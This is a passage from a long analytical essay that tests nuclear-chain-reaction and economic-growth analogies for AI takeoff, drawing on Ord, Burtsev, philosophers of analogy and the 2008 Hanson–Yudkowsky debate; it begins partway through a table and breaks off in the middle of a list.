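| 0 (no feedback) | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to produce different kinds of behavior, so these runs are not forecasts. But they show that nothing sudden happens at 1. A run that peaked at 0.99 would look almost the same as the one that peaks at 1.06, and both would be much faster than a run with no feedback.

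R also falls back below 1 in every run that crosses the threshold, because progress becomes very hard near the limit of current methods. A new approach to building AI could raise that limit and start another period of amplification. An AI takeoff might therefore consist of several bursts.

In Burtsev's model, takeoff also need not happen inside one project, because laboratories that learn from one another can cross the threshold together, as software and chip research can. If each of three laboratories has an R of 0.6 from its own work, and discoveries from each of the other two add 0.25, the network has an R of 1.1. That network is above the threshold, but it is closer to Hanson's picture of progress spread across many firms than to Yudkowsky's picture of a single machine.

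### How fast a lead can grow

Burtsev's model includes a delay, τ, between an improvement and its return as better research. This is the loop's generation time. When research is so fast that the delay becomes the main obstacle, a lead grows by a factor of Rⁿ over n development cycles, just as a neutron population without an outside source grows by a factor of kⁿ over n generations. The lead's growth rate approaches ln(R)/τ, a limit that extra research cannot raise.

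For an R of 1.5, ln(R) is about 0.405. If a development cycle takes six months, a small lead grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in 6/0.405 months, or about 15 months. If a cycle takes one month, the same growth takes about 2.5 months.

These are the fastest possible times for that R, and current research might be much slower. Suppose that software efficiency triples every year and that each 1% improvement makes further progress 0.6% harder. With the same R of 1.5, Burtsev's full equation gives about 4.5 years for a lead to multiply by e if a cycle takes six months, and about 3.3 years if it takes one month. Shortening the cycle from six months to one makes a lead grow only about a third faster, because the pace of research is still the main constraint.

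The delay resembles that of delayed neutrons, which limited the growth of Fermi's reaction however quickly the prompt neutrons moved. But Burtsev gives every improvement the same delay, so nothing in the model corresponds to prompt neutrons. In real AI research, some loops take much longer than others. According to Ord, an AI can redesign the software that manages its own work in seconds, while better training methods take months and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades.

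Extending Burtsev's limiting formula to two loops shows why this matters. Suppose that R totals 1.5, and that some improvements feed back after one day and the rest after two years. If the one-day loop contributes 0.9 and the two-year loop 0.6, a lead takes about 14 months to grow by a factor of e. If the one-day loop contributes 1.1 and the two-year loop 0.4, it takes about 10 days. Growth is so much faster in the second case because the one-day loop contributes more than 1 and can therefore sustain itself without the slower loop, which is the counterpart of prompt criticality.

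In *Delayed Neutrons* (2026), Mark Pesce of the University of Sydney explicitly compares training runs, chip factories and human approvals to delayed neutrons. He argues that AI research remains governable only while the delays these create last, and that they are already eroding. Researchers are building systems that learn after deployment instead of waiting for the next training run, and competition gives companies a reason to drop human approvals.

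Pesce suggests adding the delays together to find the pace of the whole process. That works for steps that must follow one another, such as training a model and then approving its release, but not for separate feedback loops, since slow chip factories need not hold back software research that sustains itself. The share of AI progress that depends on slow steps could also change from year to year, unlike the share of delayed neutrons in a nuclear fuel.

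Yudkowsky expects an AI to make very large gains by rewriting its code and using computers it can get quickly. Ord disagrees. He thinks the fastest feedback loops affect only a tiny part of AI research and would soon run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same. For example, an AI that repeatedly redesigned the software around it would eventually gain little more unless someone also improved the underlying model. If Ord is right, the fast loops are subcritical by themselves, and the slower ones determine how quickly AI improves.

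### Why singular growth needs ever shorter rounds

The economists' equation treats progress as continuous, as if each tiny improvement immediately helped with the next. Ord objects that real feedback comes in rounds, and that this changes which kinds of growth are possible.

Suppose A starts at 2 and each round adds A². Over four rounds, A grows from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. Growth this fast soon overtakes any exponential, but A is still finite after every round. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after half a round, before the first successor system exists.

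Ord's theorem gives the exact condition for singular growth. Let Tₙ be the time that round n takes, and let ΔAₙ be the amount it adds to capability. Growth is singular if and only if both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. If it fails, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability at that date is finite. If the second condition fails, capability never passes some ceiling, even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

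A toy model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. Computing speed first doubles in two years. AI researchers running on the faster computers then need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite.

Growth can be singular only if the rounds shrink fast enough for their total time to be finite. If the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the rounds shrink towards zero, but a thousand take about 7.5 years, a million take about 14.4, and the total has no limit. Growth then cannot be singular, however much each round adds. If the total time is finite, growth can be singular even when each round adds the same amount as the last, or a little less.

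The theorem is about generation time, not doubling time. If every round takes a year but brings a larger proportional gain than the one before, the doubling time of capability shrinks towards zero. Growth is then faster than exponential, but capability does not become infinite in a finite time.

Davidson and colleagues' simulation of connected feedback loops reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Ord's theorem allows rapid acceleration over those years but implies that real progress would depart from the simulated path once the rounds of feedback could get no shorter. Economists who use such models generally expect them to break down before they reach infinity, and Ord identifies a likely reason.

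Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could shorten the rounds all the way to zero. If each round improved AI by a constant percentage, he would expect an explosion to have four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so progress accelerates.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and AI improves exponentially at a machine's pace.
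4. AI approaches some limit, and progress levels off.

For example, suppose each round improves AI by 50%, the first takes a year, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before. If rounds could keep getting shorter without limit, AI would become infinitely capable after ten years. If no round can be shorter than a month, acceleration stops after a little over nine years, when capability has grown about 17,000-fold. From then on, capability grows about 130-fold a year.

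In Ord's third phase, AI research would behave like a chain reaction with a constant k and a fixed generation time. The economic analogy would describe the acceleration before that phase. But this sequence assumes that each round brings the same percentage gain. If the percentage kept rising after the rounds had reached their minimum length, progress would continue to accelerate without reaching a singularity.

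### Researchers who get in each other's way

Neutrons hardly affect one another, so twice as many cause twice as many fissions. But researchers may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The economists' λ allows for some of this, but using it means assuming that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same percentage, no matter how large the workforce already is.

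Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, finds that implausible. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory whose managers want to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes with today's tools, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, could let more people work at once.

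The outcome then depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual condition for an explosion (r above 1) still applies. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, AI could raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely, even with r above 1.

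Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. The time limit would help separate the effect of crowding from that of problems getting harder.

### No agreed scale for intelligence

Physicists can count fissions, so everyone who measures a pile correctly gets the same k, but intelligence has no comparable unit. Yudkowsky defined it as efficient optimization across many domains, meaning the ability to find rare, good solutions to many kinds of problem with little computation. He warned that this definition might not suit a study of the intelligence explosion, because it doesn't correspond closely to anything in the historical record.

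The lack of a unit also affects his argument for an "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI that puts work w into improving itself gets back only log(w). One reader wondered, in a comment on his announcement, what units the work was in. If the unit is years, 1,000 years of research would return about seven years' worth, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. If the unit is days, the same research is 365,000 days of work and would return only about 13 days' worth, because the logarithm of 365,000 is about 12.8.

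People who agree on which of two AI systems is more intelligent can still disagree about whether progress is accelerating. Ord gives the example of chess computers, whose improvement can correctly be described as either steady or exponential. Their ratings on the standard Elo scale have risen by roughly equal amounts each year, but an Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so those odds have grown exponentially.

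The same problem affects tests for acceleration. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be accelerating, but the percentage growth of its logarithm could fall every month. Singular growth is more robust, because if a quantity reaches infinity at some date, so does its logarithm.

Economists mostly avoid the problem by measuring efficiency, which has a natural unit. But Ord points out that greater efficiency means more AI researchers, not more intelligent ones. He treats models that measure efficiency as something like a lower bound, since AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent.

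Burtsev's scale is based on how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks becomes. He calls it a local measure of research ability, "not a universal scalar measure of intelligence". It works well for small improvements on familiar tasks. But if no earlier system could do a task at any price, the scale has no starting cost to compare with, so it cannot capture the breakthroughs that might matter most.

A loop could also be above 1 on one measure and below 1 on another. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimizing the code that trains AI, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. AI might improve at an accelerating rate in the narrow abilities without improving nearly as much in the broad ones.

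Some measures could reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. A system that fails on one task in a hundred completes about a hundred tasks between failures, and if it improves to one failure in a thousand, it completes about a thousand. If it stops failing altogether, that number becomes infinite, even though its success rate has only risen from 99.9% to 100%.

Ord thinks METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, has a similar weakness. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. An AI with an infinite time horizon could reliably do tasks of any length, but only tasks like those in the test. It could still be worse than people at other things, such as learning from a few examples.

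## What makes an argument from analogy sound, and do these two pass?

Every analogy compares things that differ in some ways, so differences between AI research and a nuclear pile, or between AI research and past economic growth, do not by themselves make the comparison useless. Pupils can learn something true about circuits by comparing them to plumbing, even though water is wet and electric current isn't. Philosophers have tried to work out which differences matter.

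The simplest argument from analogy infers that because the source and the target are alike in some ways, a further feature of the source also belongs to the target. The philosopher John Norton calls this "bare analogy" in *The Material Theory of Induction* and notes that it allows far too many conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an absurd example based on the fact that "has the same color as" among swans has the same logical structure as "has the same length as" among line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but nobody expects line segments of the same length to do so.

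John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the chance that they agree in another is 0.9. But people can count properties however they like. Someone who wants to show that AI resembles a nuclear pile can list "has a threshold", "can run away" and "needs a critical mass" as three likenesses, while a critic can list them as one.

### A causal link inside the source

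The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter tests in 1966, building on terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the known likenesses between source and target, and the negative analogy is the known differences. The neutral analogy is whatever holds in the source and might or might not hold in the target. For a nuclear pile and AI research, the positive analogy includes the fact that output feeds back into input. The negative analogy includes the fact that fissions are all alike, while improvements to AI vary. Whether AI has a counterpart to prompt criticality is part of the neutral analogy, and a forecast of a takeoff within hours depends on it.

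Hesse required that, within the source, the known similarities be causally linked to the feature being carried over to the target. She also required that the target not lack anything essential to that link. Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a flowing fluid. The quantity of a fluid stays the same as it moves, which is central to the theory of fluids. The analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard when physicists discovered that the quantity of heat can change.

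The causal link is very strong in the pile, because physicists know why neutrons multiply when k is above 1. It is weaker in the growth record, where Hanson estimated the size of the next jump from the sizes of earlier ones rather than from a cause they all share. In the 2008 post *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky asked why the jumps to farming and industry had happened, why they were similar to each other, and whether the same causes were still operating.

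An argument from analogy can sometimes be plausible without a known causal link. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its color, crooked path and sulfurous smell. Metal points attract laboratory electricity, so he guessed that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts his argument as plausible. However, Franklin had a long list of similarities and called for an experiment, whereas the growth record contains only two jumps from one human economy to another, and nobody can test a third in advance.

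### Matching relations instead of appearances

The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in 1983 that good analogies match relations, not surface features. An electron looks nothing like a planet, but both orbit something that attracts them. In her theory, a relation is more likely to carry over from one case to the other if it belongs to a system of connected relations that both share.

The nuclear analogy does very well by this standard. Graphite bricks look nothing like a data center, but the outside source, the multiplication, the delays and the threshold form a connected system, and one can propose AI counterparts for most of its parts. This probably explains some of the analogy's appeal.

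However, a more complete match does not always make a better argument. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is frozen too, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. Yet the case for life is stronger for the warmer Mars, because cold makes life less likely. Similarly, comparing chip factories to delayed neutrons makes the nuclear analogy more complete, but it doesn't make it more likely that chip factories set the pace of AI progress.

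### Stating the link and checking it

Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, requires the person making the argument to state how, in the source, the known similarities lead to the further feature. He also requires that the same kind of link could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it.

For example, among all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, the cube might have the largest volume among all boxes with a given surface area. To test this analogy, Bartha would list what the proof for rectangles relies on and check whether any of that fails in three dimensions, rather than count the ways in which rectangles resemble boxes.

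We can treat the nuclear analogy in the same way. Near the end of the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that people could not count on having time to react to an AI. He wrote that a prompt-critical sphere of plutonium can double its neutron output in a tenth of a second, and that computers, like neutrons, are already much faster than human thought. But the neutrons in Fermi's pile were also far faster than human thought, and people could still control the pile because its reaction could not sustain itself without delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires more than fast chips. AI research would also have to sustain itself through its fast steps alone, and nobody knows whether it could.

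A more modest conclusion is that feedback in AI research has a critical strength, below which a disturbance fades and above which it grows. In a nuclear pile, this link between strength and growth depends on k staying about the same from one generation to the next. A constant k is doubtful for AI capability as a whole, since improvements get harder to find and AI gets better at finding them. It is more reasonable for the leads in Burtsev's model, because the strength of the feedback hardly changes while a lead is small.

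In the economists' equation, more researchers find more ideas, but each advance makes the next one harder. The equation carries over to AI only if extra AI systems add to research roughly as extra people do. Some evidence counts against that, such as METR's finding that agents soon ran out of improvements in a contest, but not enough to rule it out.

Bartha claims only that passing his conditions makes a conclusion plausible enough to investigate, which does not make it probable. He acknowledges that the conditions may be too vague or too permissive.

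### A fact instead of a rule

Norton thinks the search for general conditions is a mistake, because every refinement still leaves something to intuition. In his view, a particular fact justifies each good analogy. Galileo's telescope showed points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. Mountaintops on Earth catch the sun in the same way at dawn, so Galileo concluded that the moon had mountains. This was a good inference because light and shadow work the same way in both places. It didn't matter how much else the moon had in common with the Earth.

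Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formula exists but thinks general criteria still have a role alongside the facts. Norton replies in *Material Theory Responses* that a pattern continues only where conditions in the world favor that particular pattern, and whether they do is a factual matter.

According to the encyclopedia, Norton's theory gives little guidance when the fact that two cases are supposed to share is what people want to find out. In the nuclear analogy for takeoff, that fact is that each improvement to AI speeds up later research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. Anyone who knew this was true could predict acceleration without the analogy. Norton is probably right about what would settle the question, but forecasters have to make predictions before they know whether it is true.

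### What the analogy is for

How strictly we should judge an analogy depends on its purpose. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, lists teaching, mental models of unfamiliar subjects, creative work and persuasion among its uses. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, distinguishes analogies that make predictions from those that supply concepts. In arguments about takeoff, people use analogies to suggest a hypothesis, show that something is possible, supply a number, or explain.

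Suggesting a hypothesis takes the least evidence, because the testing comes later. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect researchers had seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might also relieve pain, like morphine. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed he was right.

One real case is enough to show that something is possible, but it must be a case of the same thing. The Industrial Revolution shows that an economy's growth rate can rise several times over, but not that an economy can double in a week.

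An analogy needs the most evidence when it is used to supply a number, because the number carries over only if whatever determines it in the source also determines it in the target. For example, engineers can predict the stresses in some planned structures by building a system of pipes and measuring how water flows through it, because the same equations govern both.

An analogy used to explain helps people understand something the speaker knows on other grounds, as when a teacher compares a circuit to plumbing. But it can mislead, because an analogy can be just as clear and memorable when the target works differently.

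| Use | Nuclear pile | Growth record | Research equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a hypothesis | Good. It gives people a reason to look for a threshold and for slow steps that set the pace. | Good. It raises the possibility that growth will jump with little warning. | Good. They identify two effects to compare: extra AI researchers and harder problems. |
| Show that something is possible | Weak. A pile has a real threshold, but it isn't a case of research. | Good for a large jump in growth, which has happened. Weak for doubling in weeks, which has not. | Fair. They show that progress could accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if AI can replace researchers. |
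| Supply a number | Bad. The 0.65% margin comes from uranium-235 and is different even for plutonium. | Bad. Two jumps with no established common cause could precede a third of almost any size. | Fair. Researchers can measure the exponents, but most estimates so far come from human research. |
| Explain | Good for showing when slow steps matter. Misleading about growth above the threshold, which is exponential in a pile but accelerates in the research equations. | Weak. It shows when growth sped up but not why. Kremer's model does better. | Good for showing how progress can speed up despite harder problems. Weak on how AI becomes more intelligent. |

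The research equations do best on numerical questions partly because they can develop from an analogy into an ordinary model. Economists developed them for human research, so applying them to AI begins as an analogy. As researchers replace the borrowed exponents with ones measured in AI, the equations can be judged by how well they account for data about AI instead of by how similar AI research is to human research.

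### Deep causes or useful abstractions

Yudkowsky distrusted analogies even though he used the Chicago pile as one. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (June 2008), he compared reasoning from resemblance to the magical belief that pouring water on the ground will bring rain. A computer chip adds because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, and it would work just as well if no abacus had ever existed. If the designer makes a mistake, someone can find it and fix it, whereas a machine that was supposed to work only because it resembled something else has no particular step to correct when it fails.

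Yudkowsky's main example has aged poorly, as a later reader pointed out. He wrote that expecting a neural network to think because it resembles a brain was "science by voodoo doll", but today's leading AI systems are neural networks. The resemblance was a good reason to try them, though he was right that it guaranteed nothing. He judged an analogy that suggested a hypothesis as if it had to prove one. A reader of his follow-up post, *Failure By Analogy*, argued similarly that because birds flap their wings, flapping is a sensible thing to try in a flying machine, as long as you treat it as a guess.

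Hanson objected to the distinction between surface and depth. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, a post from November 2008, he argued that a hammer's mass and volume matter when you want to know how hard it is to carry, while its length and conductivity matter when you are deciding whether to hold it up in a lightning storm. A mask with the same color and texture as the hammer is only superficially similar if you are packing a toolbox, but those similarities are what matter if you are decorating a wall. Hanson concluded that we should ask which abstractions are useful for the purpose at hand. For predicting how machine minds will arrive, he thought the useful ones came from research on innovation and economic growth.

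Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) that people choose the relevant features by picturing causes, whether they notice it or not. For example, mass and volume are not quite enough to tell you how hard something is to carry. A thin pin ten feet long has little of either, but you know it would be a nuisance to pack because you can imagine trying to fit it into a toolbox. He also objected to Hanson's use of the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, because grouping them under one word came close to assuming that they were alike.

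Yudkowsky's own method depended on the kind of problem. If you can predict every part precisely, as with the path of a moon rocket, you can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before. If a case is one of many with similar causes, as with most project schedules, past results are a better guide than a detailed plan. But if the causes have changed, he thought the best you can do is picture the new ones and draw rough conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side. He called this the "weak inside view". He had trouble thinking of a historical case in which this approach had competed with extrapolation, so there was no record of how well it worked.

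### Testing close to home

Hanson thought it was far too easy to invent new abstractions. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, he gave the example of explaining the empty regions of the distant universe with a new kind of matter. In his view, we should ask where we could find or make that matter nearby before trusting the theory. He wanted Yudkowsky's ideas to pass a similar test before anyone applied them to AI.

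Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have predicted the arrival of human intelligence using only abstractions that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. His rule of using only such abstractions protects people from bad theories, but it can also leave them without a good one when something new happens.

In *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky added that nearby tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because several abstractions can fit the same data. The steady improvement of computer chips could reflect the passage of time, rising investment with diminishing returns, or the work of researchers who think at a certain speed. These explanations may fit the past equally well, but they lead to different predictions if the researchers start running on the chips.

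His other example was a well-known model from growth theory that treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. If people combine ideas three at a time, 100 ideas give 161,700 possible combinations. The model uses only the fact that there are more ideas than people can explore. Data that fit the model therefore support that fact, not the account of how ideas arise.

In the comments, Yudkowsky imagined that the computers of 1970 could already run a researcher as capable as a human. He asked whether chips would then have improved on the same schedule, and which tested abstraction gave the answer. Hanson pointed to his own model of an economy with machine intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that machine workers in that model became cheaper but never faster than people. He also asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a standard model before it no longer counted as tested.

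Hanson explained that economists usually start with a single quantity for labor that combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed. Yudkowsky answered that nine women can't have a baby in one month, so making researchers a hundred times as fast could help much more than hiring a hundred times as many. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed differently.

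This disagreement was more productive than the one about precedents because it concerned something people can measure. Economists now use λ to represent the effect of adding researchers, and Trammell's proposed experiment on crowding would help measure it for AI. Hanson was right that economists had tested their ideas far more than Yudkowsky had tested his, but they had tested them only on human researchers.

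### Choosing a fair reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases used to get a base rate for a new case. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complained about "reference class tennis". If one AI suddenly takes off, people will say that it was like the origin of life and unlike the invention of agriculture. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say the reverse. If nothing happens, they will compare the idea to a failed prophecy of the apocalypse. Whichever comparison they make will seem obvious afterward, but that doesn't help anyone choose one now.

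In a comment on the same post, Yudkowsky suggested removing the labels and listing the bare events. People began to plant crops, and the economy grew faster. Later they built factories, and it grew faster again. He thought that without a label such as "growth mode", we can infer little from these events about a program that rewrites itself. But his own precedents do no better on this test. We can't infer much about such a program from the fact that a molecule began to copy itself, or that neutrons multiplied in a stack of graphite and uranium.

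Another test is whether the cases have similar causes. *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, mentions Greek philosophers who compared life and death to waking and sleeping. People wake after they sleep, but this is no evidence that they live after they die, because the underlying processes are so different. A reader of *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* suggested that the cases should be exchangeable, a condition from probability theory. Roughly, this means that before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect different outcomes from different cases. Past growth modes and AI do not clearly meet this condition, since with AI the inventor changes too.

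Hanson worried more about people who dismiss every reference class, because they always find a reason why their own case is an exception, as investors did during the dot-com boom. In *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, he imagined a company that studies many models of demand for its product. In nearly all of them, the company either loses most of a million-dollar investment or soon makes billions. It therefore argues that the investment is worthwhile even if the chance of success is only 0.1%. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments ever make billions, however many models predict it. He thought Yudkowsky's claim that AI would either stall or explode had the same weakness.

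Yudkowsky answered that no universal law prevents explosive growth, since some companies, such as Microsoft and Google, do grow that way. His examples show that it is possible, while Hanson's point is about how often it happens. Hanson's warning is a good reason to start with a low probability of an explosion, but evidence about AI could raise that probability.

### A powerful abstraction meets the real world

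In a series of conversations with Yudkowsky published in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that Yudkowsky's early writing on recursive self-improvement had focused too much on one very powerful abstraction, optimization applied to itself. Ngo thought that even powerful abstractions get messier when applied to the real world. By overlooking this, he argued, Yudkowsky had come to expect a dramatic jump from a little self-improvement to a great deal, with little time in between for people to learn and prepare.

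Yudkowsky replied that messiness by itself predicts very little unless you can say in which direction it will change the outcome. He thought his mistake was instead that he had concentrated on self-improvement and missed the simpler possibility that AI could gain a great deal of ability just from scaling up. He did not think this refuted his argument about what self-improvement would eventually do, but he found it more plausible that AI would spend a while at interesting levels below superintelligence before any intelligence explosion began.

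Yudkowsky is right that "the world is messy" isn't a forecast, but Ngo did forecast an intermediate period, and AI has since taken on a growing share of AI research without an immediate explosion. Messiness would also probably make the transition from needing human help to sustaining its own acceleration more gradual, because AI research contains many feedback loops with different strengths and delays. We can infer less from this about how fast progress would be afterward.

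### Should forecasters give up analogies?

Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion of reference classes that he would mostly decline to reason by analogy. He saw the dawn of recursive self-improvement as a distinct event from the dawn of life or of human intelligence, and he preferred to reason about its causes even if that allowed only weak, vague predictions.

There is a good argument for doing without analogies. An analogy supports a conclusion only if some fact makes the target behave like the source. If we don't know that fact, we can't rely on the analogy, and if we do, we can reason from the fact without the source. A bad analogy can also waste years of work. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms produced light as tuning forks produce sound, so they searched the colors of that light for patterns like musical harmonics. Quantum theory eventually gave a different explanation.

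We sometimes know what a quantity depends on without knowing its value. Suppose that the price of a used car depends only on its make, year, mileage, color, condition and accident history. To work out what a particular car is worth, you still need the price of another car that matches it on all six. Similarly, knowing that acceleration depends on r does not tell us what r is for AI research. Estimates of r from chess programs and image recognition are imperfect matches, but they are a better starting point than nothing.

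Reasoning about causes also borrows from familiar cases. Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that everything is new to us at some point, and that we make sense of it with abstractions we collected from old things. Yudkowsky had explained self-improvement by imagining a laborer who pushes a wheelbarrow at a constant speed. If the speed instead rises in proportion to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially rather than linearly. A reader of *Abstraction, Not Analogy* wondered whether all valid reasoning is really analogy. That definition is too broad to be useful, but it is hard to think of a model of takeoff whose form isn't borrowed from something else.

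Borrowing a model's form is safer than borrowing its conclusion. The economists' equation allows AI progress to speed up, slow down or stay steady, and measurements can help show which is happening. Someone who predicts an explosion because nuclear piles go critical has borrowed the conclusion too. Even the tuning-fork analogy was somewhat useful as a hypothesis, because it gave physicists specific patterns to look for and a way to find out it was wrong.

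## Why do people use each analogy selectively?

Nobody who compares AI with something else expects every feature of the source to carry over, and it is reasonable to leave out a feature if there is reason to think AI lacks it. But people who write about takeoff often keep the features that support their forecast and ignore the rest without giving a reason. They have drawn opposite conclusions this way from the Chicago pile, from economics and from human evolution.

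### Different lessons from one pile

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky described the control rods and Fermi's predictions in detail, and mentioned in passing that some neutrons come out late. But he drew his lesson only from the threshold. He wrote that it would have gone badly for students at the University of Chicago if Fermi had expected 57 layers of the pile to behave much like 56.

That ignores delayed neutrons. Even with 57 layers and all the cadmium removed, the intensity took a minute or two to double. Going from the half watt the pile reached to a megawatt would have taken another 21 doublings. A team that expected nothing to happen would have had some time to hear the counters roaring and push a rod back in.

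In their 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares used delayed neutrons to warn about narrow margins, while Pesce used them to argue that AI research stays governable only as long as it has slow steps. An optimist could say that delayed neutrons are a natural brake that nobody had to design.

A reader called Tyrrell used the 2008 story to argue against Yudkowsky. Fermi had a powerful theory that predicted a sharp change between layers 56 and 57, where someone without the theory would have expected nothing special. Tyrrell thought that Hanson was the one with an established theory in this debate, and that Hanson had used it to give Yudkowsky's scenario a low probability. Tyrrell compared Yudkowsky to a critic who warned Fermi that something unexpected might happen between layers 32 and 33 but could not find a mistake in Fermi's calculations.

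Another reader, Chris Hibbert, answered that Fermi had a precise mechanism and had confirmed its predictions by experiment, while Hanson had drawn a rough line through a few historical events. Hibbert added that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either. Hanson replied that growth theory was far less precise than nuclear physics but at least as well constrained by evidence as Yudkowsky's theories. Hibbert granted this. Tyrrell admitted that the comparison was poor, and had mainly wanted Yudkowsky to say where Hanson's reasoning went wrong.

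Yudkowsky took the threshold from the nuclear analogy but left out the tested theory. Tyrrell used that theory to defend a forecast of no sudden change. Hibbert's objection applies to both uses, because neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had measurements comparable to Fermi's foil counts.

One later comment was more useful because the reader asked which features of the nuclear analogy Hanson and Yudkowsky each accepted. The reader wondered whether Hanson thought there would still be time to push in the control rods if AI improved faster than expected, and whether Yudkowsky thought it was more as if Fermi had almost built a bomb. The reader treated the level AI might eventually reach as a separate question, like the difference between nuclear and chemical energy.

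People also use nuclear history selectively when they argue about policy. Some call for an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and others call for a Manhattan Project. Those who want AI research kept secret sometimes cite the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged his colleagues to stop publishing. In the popular version, this secrecy led German scientists to give up on graphite and use heavy water, which crippled their program. But the historian Mark Walker, working from German records, wrote in 1989 that a German physicist had realized impure graphite had spoiled the measurements and told the army how to make graphite pure enough. The army chose heavy water mainly for economic reasons.

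### Economics with and without an explosion

Yudkowsky said in 2008 that economists leave out where discoveries come from, which was itself a selective account of economics. Before he withdrew the claim, a commenter sent him a paper on teaching innovation, and he replied that the paper was about ideas in the economy, not an economy of ideas. By 2013 he was calling his own report on self-improvement "microeconomics".

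Hibbert was not satisfied with endogenous growth theory, the research that had changed Yudkowsky's mind. He thought the models generalized from past experience with research funding and education and had no mechanism that anyone could extend to minds that learn faster than ours.

People who expect slow progress can cite diminishing returns and bottlenecks from economics without mentioning the models in which growth explodes. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between an economist and an AI researcher, Clancy and Besiroglu note that many economists doubt AI will speed up growth dramatically. But economic theory doesn't require this doubt. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek survey models in which AI produces goods, helps with research, or does both. They write that many economists have taken the possibility of a dramatic change seriously since at least 1960,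 when Herbert Simon predicted that machines would soon replace all human labor.

Someone who expects an explosion can just as easily use the analogy selectively, by replacing the researchers in Jones's equation with AI and leaving out experiments. Both sides can even cite the same data, since Whitfill and Wu found that labor could replace computing power very well or not at all, depending on how large a useful experiment has to be.

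People can cite *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) both for and against rapid growth. The paper makes the most ambitious assumption about AI, that computing power can do all economically valuable work, which someone who expects rapid growth can cite. But in its model, output eventually grows in proportion to computing power and labor, so the economy grows only as fast as people or machines can add computers. Someone who doesn't expect rapid growth can cite that result.

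*Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, an online essay, complains more broadly that economists reduce a complicated world to about ten numbers and a few equations. It argues that deciding what to leave out is much harder than solving the equations, and that the usual choices do not suit a world with human-level AI. The same objection applies to explosive models, because a model that reduces AI progress to software efficiency also leaves out most of the world.

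### Does economic training create a blind spot?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, blamed some of this selection on how economists learn their subject. He had in mind AI that can do what ambitious adults do, such as starting companies and doing research. He gave four ways in which economic training makes it harder to think about such systems:

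- **Labor and capital.** Economists learn to divide inputs into people and things. Because AI isn't a person, they class it as capital and expect it to behave like a machine that waits for someone to use it.
- **Equilibrium.** They expect markets to settle at a price, but the market for AI workers might not.
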